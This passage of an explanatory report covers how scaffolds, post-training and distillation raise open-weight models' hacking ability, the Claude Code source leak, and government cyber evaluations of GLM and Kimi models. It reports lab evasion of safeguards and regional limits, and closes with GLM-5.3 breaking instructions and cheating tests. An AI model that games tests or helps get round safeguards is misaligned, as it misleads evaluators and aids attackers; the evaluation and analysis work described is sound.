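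A model may be able to write the guidance in place of a human expert. *SoK* reports that skill files written by the models that would use them lowered scores by 1.3 points on average. But in *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models built complete scaffolds for a weaker model to use on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. The best scaffold raised the weaker model's score from 0.489 to 0.912, close to the 0.939 it reached in a scaffold based on human ideas. The gains were smaller when the helped model was already strong. The study did not test finding vulnerabilities, but if this also works there, a person could use a hosted model briefly to write a scaffold and then run it indefinitely with open weights.

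The Chinese security company NSFOCUS built workflows for GLM-5.2 from the experience of its own attack testers. With these workflows, GLM-5.2 reproduced 93.63% of the known vulnerabilities in CyberGym Level 1, a benchmark that provides a short description of each vulnerability. NSFOCUS does not report GLM-5.2's score without the workflows, so their contribution is unknown.

### Hacktron's test of eight models

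The founders of Hacktron, which sells automated security testing, have published a comparison less favourable to open weights. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini ran eight models in the company's scaffold on Fider, an open-source web application. They scored each model on how many of 15 recently patched vulnerabilities it rediscovered, with serious ones counting for more. The patches came out after the models' training data ended, and the agents had no internet access.

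| Model | Scaffold | Weighted score (%) | Critical and high-severity flaws found, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Hacktron | 89 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Hacktron | 77 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Hacktron | 77 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 (open) | Hacktron | 69 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | Hacktron | 60 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 49 | 4 |
| Opus 4.8 | Hacktron | 46 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.7 (open) | Hacktron | 46 | 4 |
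| Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 43 | 4 |
| MiniMax M3 (open) | Hacktron | 20 | 2 |

Hacktron's scaffold added 40 points to GPT-5.5's score but only three to Opus 4.8's. Open-weight models in the same scaffold scored from 20% to 69%, so the choice of model still mattered. The best of them scored 20 points below GPT-5.5 in Hacktron's scaffold but 20 points above GPT-5.5 in Codex.

Every open-weight model missed one of the three critical flaws, as did Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash found it. Pedhapati and colleagues concluded that "some bugs are beyond a given model, and no harness changes that," but they tried only their own scaffold, so their experiment does not establish this. They also say that recognising this flaw required knowledge specific to the programming language Go, the kind a skill file could supply.

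Hacktron benefits commercially if customers believe its scaffold adds a lot to a model, and it has announced a partnership with OpenAI, whose model ranked first in the test. Pedhapati and colleagues suspect that safeguards limited Opus 4.8's performance. They estimate that open-weight models are three to six months behind the best closed ones, but a test on one small application is weak evidence for that estimate.

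Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) also found large effects from the company's own scaffold. The models looked for places where a web application fails to check whether a user may see a record. Semgrep's scaffold lists all the addresses at which the application accepts requests, then directs the model to each. Scores combined the share of real flaws found with the share of reports that were correct. GPT-5.5 scored 61% in this scaffold and 20% in what appears to have been Codex. GLM-5.2 scored 39% with only a prompt and a basic loop, ahead of Claude Code with either version of Opus.

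Semgrep ran GLM-5.2 only without its specialist scaffold, and Hacktron ran it only with one, so neither measured how much a specialist scaffold improves an open-weight model. That figure would matter most to someone who has downloaded the weights. Semgrep cautions that its result comes from a single run on one kind of flaw.

### Newer models and smaller scaffolds

Some developers are now removing parts of their scaffolds. PentesterLab's *Reward hacking, shrinking harnesses, LLM-first SAST and agents that cheat* (2026) describes how the security company Winfunc used GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 to find six vulnerabilities in NGINX, a widely used web server. Earlier versions of Winfunc's scaffold gave detailed instructions for tracing data through a program and checking whether an attacker could reach a flaw. The company is removing those instructions because current models can do more of this reasoning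 unaided. It still uses the scaffold to coordinate jobs, remove duplicates and validate findings, and people still decide where to look and what evidence to require.

Anthropic has found that parts of a scaffold can become obsolete within a single generation of models. Its *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work early as it approached the limit of its context window, so engineers added resets that gave it a fresh context. The problem largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, and Anthropic dropped the resets from a scaffold for building complete applications. With Opus 4.6, the scaffold's engineer also stopped dividing the work into short stages.

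But the engineer kept a planning agent and a separate agent that tested the finished application. The model built less ambitious software without the planner. The tester still caught missing features on difficult jobs. An earlier attempt to simplify the scaffold all at once had made the results worse. The engineer concluded that scaffolds remain useful as models improve, but for harder tasks.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found both patterns in a controlled comparison. It tested ten open-weight Qwen and DeepSeek models in two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode, with extended reasoning switched off. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs to existing software, OpenCode's advantage fell from about six points with an older Qwen model to 2.67 with the newest, and the newest DeepSeek model scored almost the same in either scaffold. But when the task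 was to write a whole program, only the newest models in each family consistently did better in OpenCode.

Hu and colleagues then added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and measured the effect on the program-writing task. Assistant agents designed for that task raised scores the most, by 5.91 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 4.46 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. General-purpose assistants lowered scores. Shortening the context also lowered them, probably because the models lost details they needed later. The results support IronCurtain's use of specialised agents, but they also suggest that an investigation could lose important details when each agent has only what earlier agents wrote down.

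Searching a large program for an unknown flaw is more open-ended than repairing a reported bug, so strong models may still benefit from a scaffold that divides up the search and checks the results. These models probably need less of the basic advice that helped GLM-5.1 so much in DeepSec. Developers can also train a model to do without that advice. GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 share a base model, and Iozzo attributes GLM-5.1's better performance to post-training.

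## The leaked Claude Code source and open models trained to use such scaffolds

Training can also fit a model to a particular scaffold. Anthropic develops Claude alongside its coding agent, Claude Code, and normally keeps Claude's weights and Claude Code's readable source code private. In March 2026, it published the source code by mistake.

Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Code's source in version 2.1.88, which it distributed through npm, a public library of software packages. Companies that want to keep their code private usually pack it into a compact form that computers can run but people find hard to read. This package also included a source map, a file that can turn the compact form back into the original. *Inside Claude Code*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, dates the release to 30 March. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*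 (2026), the security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file on 31 March and posted about it on X.

The Hacker News (2026) reported that the leaked source had nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines. Within hours, copies appeared in several GitHub repositories. Anthropic withdrew the package promptly, so the official version was probably available for about a day or less. By then, GitHub users had copied the source more than 40,000 times.

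Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) pointed out that the leak did not include Claude's weights. An early version of Claude Code had also accidentally exposed its source in February 2025, and Anthropic had taken that code down too.

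### What the source was worth without Claude

VentureBeat described the leaked code as a "literal blueprint" for competitors. Claude Code was then earning revenue at a rate of $2.5 billion a year. The source code of a mature scaffold contains many small decisions, such as how to word instructions, describe tools and shorten a long conversation, and other developers can copy the useful ones. Nolan expected some of them to build open-source versions.

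Before the leak, people could already run other models in Claude Code through a gateway, without the source, and Chinese developers were doing so with their own models. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026), a report from February, describes tests of the team's open-weight model in Claude Code 2.1.18. The leak let people read and alter the scaffold, which they could previously use only as Anthropic supplied it.

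Someone who copied the code still lacked Claude's weights, the services that run on Anthropic's servers, and the computing power to run a large model. They would also have to connect the scaffold to a model trained differently, and AgencyBench showed that only some open models do well in Anthropic's software.

OpenAI publishes the source of Codex, its command-line agent, so developers could already lawfully study a commercial coding agent, follow each change to it, reuse its code and build their own versions. The Claude Code leak contains only one version, which becomes outdated as Anthropic changes the product, and Anthropic gave nobody permission to reuse it. Public scaffolds had also matched or beaten Claude Code in several tests, even with Claude as the model. The leak therefore probably added little to what people could do with open weights. News coverage predicted gains for competitors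 but included no measurements of them.

Gundlach and colleagues cite the leak in arguing that companies should protect scaffolds more carefully, perhaps as carefully as weights. They think the protection a scaffold needs depends on how closely it fits one model. If Claude Code only works well with Claude, a thief needs both to get the full performance, but if it works well with any model, one leak could improve many models. Companies can make a stolen scaffold less useful by having it depend on a service that only they run, as Codex partly does.

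A scaffold like Claude Code is also harder to keep secret than weights, because it runs on customers' computers. Anthropic has to send every customer a working copy, while the weights can stay on its servers. Keeping scaffolds secret may do little to prevent misuse, however. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) acknowledges that publicly available attack frameworks now reproduce much of the scaffolding behind the 2025 espionage campaign.

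### How joint training works

Developers use reinforcement learning to instil the habits that a copied scaffold lacks. They score a model's attempts at a task and adjust its weights to make successful behaviour more likely. With joint training, they adjust the scaffold too:

1. Engineers choose a task that software can check, such as repairing a program that fails a test, and run the model on it several times inside the scaffold.
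2. The software scores each run, for example 1 if the repaired program passes and 0 if it fails.
3. Training makes the choices in the better runs more likely and those in the worse runs less likely.
4. Engineers study the remaining failures and change the scaffold where that would help.
5. They run the improved model in the improved scaffold and repeat the process.

Step 3 depends on comparing runs of the same task. The GLM-5 Team use a common method that subtracts the average score from each run's score:

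credit for run i = rᵢ − r̄

Here rᵢ is the score of one run and r̄ is the average for all runs of that task. If two of eight runs pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing run receives 0.75 and each failed run receives −0.25. Training adjusts the weights in proportion to these numbers, using only the text the model wrote, not the replies from its tools.

The credit applies to a whole run, so a successful run also reinforces any pointless steps in it. Over many tasks, steps that help should appear more often in successful runs and receive more credit overall. If all attempts at a task pass or all fail, the credits are zero and the model learns nothing from it. Developers therefore need a large supply of tasks that their model can solve only some of the time.

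Suppose a scaffold's file-editing tool requires the model to quote the exact line it wants to replace, and the model often gets the spacing wrong. Reinforcement learning would favour runs with accurate quotations, or engineers could change the tool to accept a line number. A company that controls both the model and the scaffold can choose the easier fix, while someone who controls only the scaffold has to work around the model's existing behaviour.

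### The case that this favours large companies

Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to concentrate the AI industry. Scaffolds may help expensive models more than cheap ones, which would increase the return on a large investment in training. Scaffolds are also likely to become more expensive, as companies spend computing power on improving them and combine more models in each one. Gundlach and colleagues also suspect that training a model and scaffold together gives a company an advantage, partly because only that company can examine and alter the model's weights.

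Joint training could also give a model's developer power over companies that build products with the model. For example, each new version of Claude could work better with Claude Code and worse with those companies' scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to Apple's ability to favour its own apps in its App Store.

They acknowledge that their data do not show that scaffolds and training investment reinforce each other, or that Anthropic has already benefited from joint training. Their main evidence that Anthropic has benefited is that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, one of the benchmarks in their sample. They also accept that good scaffolds could have the opposite effect by making cheap models more competitive. Other tests support both possibilities. The engineered prompt in DeepSec helped GLM-5.1 far more than GPT-5.5, but Opus was the Claude model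 most sensitive to the choice of scaffold on hard GAIA questions.

Their argument about cost assumes that a competitor would have to train a model from scratch on someone else's scaffold, which they consider prohibitively expensive. But a competitor can teach a finished base model to use scaffolds in post-training, as the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) did with its GLM-5 models, whose weights it has published.

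### An open model in Anthropic's scaffold

The GLM-5 Team compared models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in Claude Code and in Terminus 2, a simpler public scaffold.

| Model | Terminus 2 (%) | Claude Code (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | 59.3 | 57.9 | −1.4 |
| GLM-5 (open) | 56.2 | 56.2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | 39.3 | 46.4 | +7.1 |
| GLM-4.7 (open) | 41.0 | 32.8 | −8.2 |

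Claude got no advantage from its own developer's scaffold here, unlike in AgencyBench, so any benefit from joint training seems to depend on the task. GLM-4.7 did much worse in Claude Code than in Terminus 2, but its successor, GLM-5, did equally well in both. GLM-5 also had a new base model, so better agent training may not be the only reason the gap closed.

Z.ai's training software, slime, is public and lets outside agent frameworks send requests to the model during training. The GLM-5 Team say they used it for reinforcement learning across diverse frameworks. A company could in principle train an open model inside Claude Code the same way, since Claude Code can already run other models. Without the source, the company could not alter Claude Code to suit the model, but it could alter Codex or another open-source scaffold.

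This training is still expensive. Z.ai's system runs more than 1,000 attempts at once on a model with 744 billion weights. Gundlach and colleagues may therefore be right that only large companies can afford to train such models. But if one of those companies publishes its model's weights, everyone else gets the learned behavior without paying for the training.

### Where the practice tasks come from

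Reinforcement learning for agents needs thousands of tasks, each with a working environment and a reliable way to check the result. Writing them by hand would take too long, so the GLM-5 Team generated most of them with software and other models.

The programming environments came from real problem reports and the changes that had fixed them. Software rebuilt each program as it was before the fix, then looked for tests that failed before the fix and passed afterwards, to check whether the model had solved the problem, and tests that passed both times, to check whether it had broken something else. This process produced more than 10,000 environments from thousands of code repositories in nine programming languages.

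The GLM-5 Team created command-line tasks in two ways. In the first, a model proposed variations on a small set of realistic tasks. One agent built each task and its tests, and another checked that the tests matched the instructions and were hard to cheat. In the second, an agent turned a technical web page into a task, ran automatic checks on it and corrected any faults. The team kept only tasks that passed. The tasks use the format of Harbor, the public framework that Lau and colleagues used for their banking benchmark, so they are not tied to one company's software.

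Search tasks came from a network of facts that a model had extracted from more than two million web pages. Each question required several linked facts. The team discarded a question if a model without tools answered it correctly in any of eight attempts, or if an early search agent could solve it in a few steps. Another agent then checked that each remaining question had only one correct answer.

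Before reinforcement learning, the GLM-5 Team trained the model on written records of agents at work. They left the agents' mistakes in these records but did not train the model to reproduce them, so it could learn to recover from mistakes without learning to make them.

### What post-training added

The clearest evidence for the effect of post-training comes from models that share a base model. Iozzo reports that GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 do, and Z.ai's *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* lists the same size for both. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* states that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training.

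| Models | Test | Earlier model | Later model | Same base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 to GLM-5.1 | CyberGym | 48.3 | 68.7 | Yes |
| GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62.0 | 81.0 | Design also changed |
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.0 | 88.2 | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 4.6 | 28.3 | Yes |

The CyberGym scores for reproducing known vulnerabilities, 48.3 for GLM-5 and 68.7 for GLM-5.1, come from Novita AI, which sells access to models. The GLM-5 Team reported 43.2 for GLM-5, using Claude Code 2.1.18. A different scaffold version or different settings could explain the discrepancy. GLM-5.1's score is at least 20 points higher than either GLM-5 score. GLM-5.1 was available by late April, when Provos used it in IronCurtain, little more than two months after the GLM-5 report.

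Post-training also changed how long the model could work productively. According to Z.ai, GLM-5 tended to improve quickly with familiar techniques and then plateau, even with more time, while GLM-5.1 kept improving its work over hundreds of rounds and thousands of tool calls. That could explain why GLM-5.1 could direct a whole IronCurtain investigation. Its best score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was 69.0%, in Claude Code, compared with 75.1% for GPT-5.4 in Codex.

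GLM-5.2's gains have more than one possible cause, because Z.ai also changed part of the model's design and increased its context window to a million tokens. The cause of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 is clearer. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attributes it to more reinforcement learning and artificial practice environments. The improvement was largest on the newer and harder Terminal-Bench 3.0, where GLM-5.3 scored about six times as high as its predecessor (news.baeke.info, 2026) but still failed more than 70% of the tasks.

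Z.ai found that GLM-5.3's cybersecurity skills improved faster than it had expected. The largest gains were in exploiting vulnerabilities rather than finding them, and GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation benchmarks. Exploit writing was also where Mythos Preview had its clearest advantage over other models. GLM-5.3's scores show that post-training alone can greatly improve this skill in an open-weight model, but they don't show how close it came to Mythos, because the benchmarks differ. Z.ai delayed the release of the weights by two weeks for safety tests, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* links the delay to the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities.

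### Learning from another model's work

An open-weight model can also gain agent skills through distillation, in which developers train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). They collect complete records of the teacher's work, including its reasoning, its tool calls and the results it received, and train the student to produce what the teacher wrote at each step.

Distillation can be much quicker than reinforcement learning alone, in which a student model has to find a successful approach by chance before training can reinforce it. A distilled student sees successful approaches from the start and can improve on them later with reinforcement learning. Records of Claude working in Claude Code would also show how Claude uses that scaffold's tools, so distillation could pass on some of the benefits of joint training even if the student's developer hasn't done any.

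A teacher model can also help by writing tasks, grading answers or showing which problems are worth practising. The GLM-5 Team say they selected mathematics and science problems that GLM-4.7 rarely or never solved but stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. Selecting problems this way uses closed models to improve an open one, though it differs from training on those models' answers.

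AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to train a competing model in this way, and the company does not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The exchanges concentrated on reasoning as an agent, tool use and coding. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting exchanges, and within a day MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model.

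In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people affiliated with Alibaba had collected another 28.8 million exchanges, according to a news report carried by Euronext. Anthropic extended the accusations to seven Chinese developers in September and gave these figures for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
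| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

The other two were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax collected such records through a shell company that resold access to American models.

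One agent task can require many exchanges. If each task took 90, about the average number of tool calls in AgencyBench, Z.ai's 3.4 million exchanges would amount to roughly 38,000 complete tasks. The number of useful records was probably much lower, because Anthropic says Z.ai used most of its traffic to clean up outputs it had already collected.

### The replies

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusations, and Alibaba did not immediately comment on the June letter. The Chinese government gave the most direct answer. On 8 September, several US agencies published an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and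 Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers worldwide, including Americans, use, and accused the United States of a double standard.

Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, made a similar argument in June. Tian accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" that others were climbing (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic added SenseTime to its accusations three months later.

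These replies defend distillation in general more than they address the alleged fraud. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method, but objects to fake accounts, stolen payment details and evasion of its regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) noted that illicit distillation is hard to distinguish from standard industry practice, and that Anthropic had itself settled a copyright case.

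### How much distillation contributed

Counts of exchanges measure how much material a company may have collected, but not how much its models improved. Anthropic wrote in February that the rapid progress of Chinese developers depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. In September it said its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies had collected. A student model could acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities from exchanges that contained little on either subject, because better general reasoning helps with almost every task. But Anthropic published no figures for any of these effects. It also competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported the export controls that restrict their access to chips, so it has an interest in a large estimate.

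Other assessments are more cautious. Just Security reports that the Brookings Institution thinks distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers come close to American models with far less computing power. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the US agencies nor Anthropic quantified distillation's contribution to China's AI sector as a whole.

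Anthropic's figures for Z.ai cover June and July, after the release of GLM-5.1, so the traffic they count can't explain the rise in CyberGym scores from GLM-5 to GLM-5.1. Z.ai could have distilled other models earlier, or used Claude without Anthropic noticing, but the February accusations did not mention Z.ai.

Distillation may have contributed more to GLM-5.3. According to Anthropic, before the model's release Z.ai's researchers turned public data on vulnerabilities into hacking puzzles and collected solutions from another American company's best model. They used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. They had first tried Anthropic's stronger Fable model but stopped because its cybersecurity safeguards made the results less useful. This account is hard to reconcile with Z.ai's description of GLM-5.3's cyber skill as an unexpected result of more post-training, although both could be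 partly true, since deliberate training on hacking puzzles could produce a larger gain than the company expected.

A developer could measure the effect of distillation by training two copies of one base model on the same practice tasks, also training one copy on the closed model's records, and testing both in the same scaffold. Neither Anthropic nor the Chinese companies have published such a comparison for the models in dispute.

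The cause of an improvement matters more for how quickly the next open-weight model will improve than for what people can do with weights they have already downloaded, which it doesn't affect. If progress depends heavily on distillation, closed developers can slow it by restricting access to their best models. Anthropic reports no attempts to distil Mythos Preview, which it never offered to the general public. Restricting access will have less effect if progress comes mostly from generated tasks and reinforcement learning.

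### Open models that may have been Claude

Anthropic's September accusations also raise a problem for tests of open-weight models. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, including almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and returned Claude's answers as though they came from Kimi. It says DeepSeek did the same with selected requests from people using coding scaffolds such as Claude Code and OpenCode.

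If this is true, a researcher who tested Kimi or DeepSeek through its developer's own servers could have received some answers from Claude. The results would then overstate what the downloadable weights can do. Tests in coding scaffolds would have been especially vulnerable to this error. Anthropic does not connect the forwarded requests to any published benchmark result. Researchers can avoid the problem by running the downloaded weights on computers they control.

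## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests and the value of large token budgets

People who run downloaded weights also decide how much computing to spend on each task, while hosted products sell extra computing as a premium feature. In a study published in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests leading AI models, gave open and closed models the same large token budgets for simulated cyberattacks. It used the results to estimate how many months the open-weight models trailed the closed ones.

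### How extra computing raises a score

A model can use extra tokens for longer reasoning, more steps or more attempts. With longer reasoning, it can check an idea before acting on it. With more steps, an agent can run a command, read the error and try something else. A user can also start several copies of the model on the same task and keep whichever one succeeds.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

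1 − (1 − p)^k

Here (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. With p = 5%, the chance of at least one success is about 64% in 20 attempts and more than 99% in 100.

Real gains are smaller because a model cannot solve some tasks however many times it tries. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each task in one half of a test and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate for a single attempt is still 5%, but 20 attempts per task solve only 44% of the tasks, and no number of attempts can solve more than half. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not fully independent. OpenAI's estimate that gpt-oss needed 367 attempts per hacking challenge to solve 75% of them holds only if the model was capable of solving at least 75%.

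A long attack is a chain of steps, and retrying one step uses far fewer tokens than starting again. An agent that completes each of 32 steps with 95% probability finishes the chain only 19% of the time. A second complete run raises the chance of at least one success to 35%. If the agent can instead notice a failed step and retry it once, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the agent finishes the chain 92% of the time. An agent that cannot do one of the steps at all will not finish, however often it retries.

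### Premium modes and their open equivalents

OpenAI sells Pro versions of its models that spend more computing on each answer. On the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Pro versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 score between 0.5 and 1.6 points above the ordinary ones. This advantage is well within the margin of error. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the advantage equals roughly two to six weeks of progress. The extra computing may help more on particular hard tasks than on this average.

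Other hosted modes run several agents at once. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, with four agents in parallel, scored 1.8 points higher on BrowseComp than the single model. People with open weights can do the same by starting several copies of a model, or by having one copy divide the work among the others. Public frameworks such as OpenHands already support this. Repeated passes by cheap models also helped AISLE's scanner find more vulnerabilities.

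### AISI's results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, analysing compiled programs and breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security knowledge, and eight required more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

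The other was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
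| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber range | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber range | None (below Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

AISI puts the lag behind closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. This somewhat understates the lag for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the cyber range than Sonnet 4.5, a model that was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for cyber work.

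GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of the range with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A better scaffold might help with planning, as IronCurtain's written journal does, but would help less if the model lacked the hacking skill.

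AISI considers the range results weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has only a few ranges. The ranges also had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts, so a real company's network could be much harder to attack.

### Whether a large budget is a hosted advantage

AISI estimated costs from the developers' advertised prices. For the narrow tasks, it compared each open-weight model with a closed one on tasks that both solved every time.

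| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token range run | Cost per narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | About $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | About $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

At DeepSeek's earlier prices, one Opus run cost as much as about 71 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek raised its prices for generated text by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August. Even if the whole bill had risen 4.6-fold, a V4-Pro run would cost only about $5.50.

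Released models can therefore be run with large token budgets too. Ten range runs with GLM-5.2 cost about $460, which many individuals could afford, and the same runs with Opus cost nearly twice as much. But the closed models got further with the same number of tokens. Opus 4.6 continued past the point where GLM-5.2 stalled, and V4-Pro's low price is little help if an attack depends on a step the model cannot complete.

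When AISI repeated the narrow tests with its full set of 96 tasks and a larger budget of 50 million tokens per task, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before.

Large token budgets also make misuse of a hosted product easier to detect, because an intrusion attempt that uses 100 million tokens gives the provider a lot of activity to examine.

### What the government tests isolate

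AISI gave the models tools in its own test setup rather than comparing finished products such as Claude Code. The differences between models therefore come mainly from the weights, plus how well each model happened to suit the setup. The tests don't measure how much a provider's own scaffold would have added.

AISI did little to draw out the open-weight models' best performance and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them. The underestimate could be larger, since an engineered prompt helped GLM-5.1 far more than GPT-5.5 in the DeepSec experiment. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that evaluating models in isolation materially understates the risk, because attackers use a model together with a scaffold and tools. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government, so it benefits when officials take the threat seriously.

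CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 for the US government, also from July, reached a similar result by a different method. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on servers it rented, so the model's developer could not have passed requests to another model. It tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the providers' filters switched off, but the models' trained refusals remained.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (%) | Opus 4.8 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) | Mythos Preview (%) |
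|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (writing exploits) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

CAISI combined its benchmarks using item response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of successes and failures. On its scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a given task. GLM-5.2's cyber ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. This agrees with AISI's narrow tests. GLM-5.2's general ability lagged by six months.

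How far GLM-5.2 appears to trail the closed models depends heavily on the benchmark. It looks level with them in school mathematics because every model scores near the maximum. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, it scored about half as high as Mythos Preview. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below even Opus 4.6 on a software test that could not have leaked into its training data.

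### Later tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

AISI said it would run Kimi K3 through the same tests once the weights were public. Meanwhile, it and CAISI published a quicker study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July, four days before Moonshot had promised to release the weights. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models. Antipov (2026), in *17 из 32*, reported that Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps, which would be further than GLM-5.2 usually got if this was the same cyber range.

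Kimi K3 matched the best closed models on BrowseComp within weeks. So an open-weight model can match closed ones at web research and still be well behind them at hacking.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) gives the company's own results, in which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 trailed both models on ExploitBench.

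Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). The security research firm Irregular tested the model on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes this as the firm's best result so far from an openly available model, though still behind the leading closed ones. The number of scenarios completed at least once rises with the number of attempts, so it is a poor measure of the model's reliability.

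In separate tests, Irregular caught GLM-5.3 breaking its instructions. Pogorelec (2026) warns in the headline *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that a right answer may not reflect the skill a test is meant to measure. Testers need to read the records of a model's work as well as count its successes.

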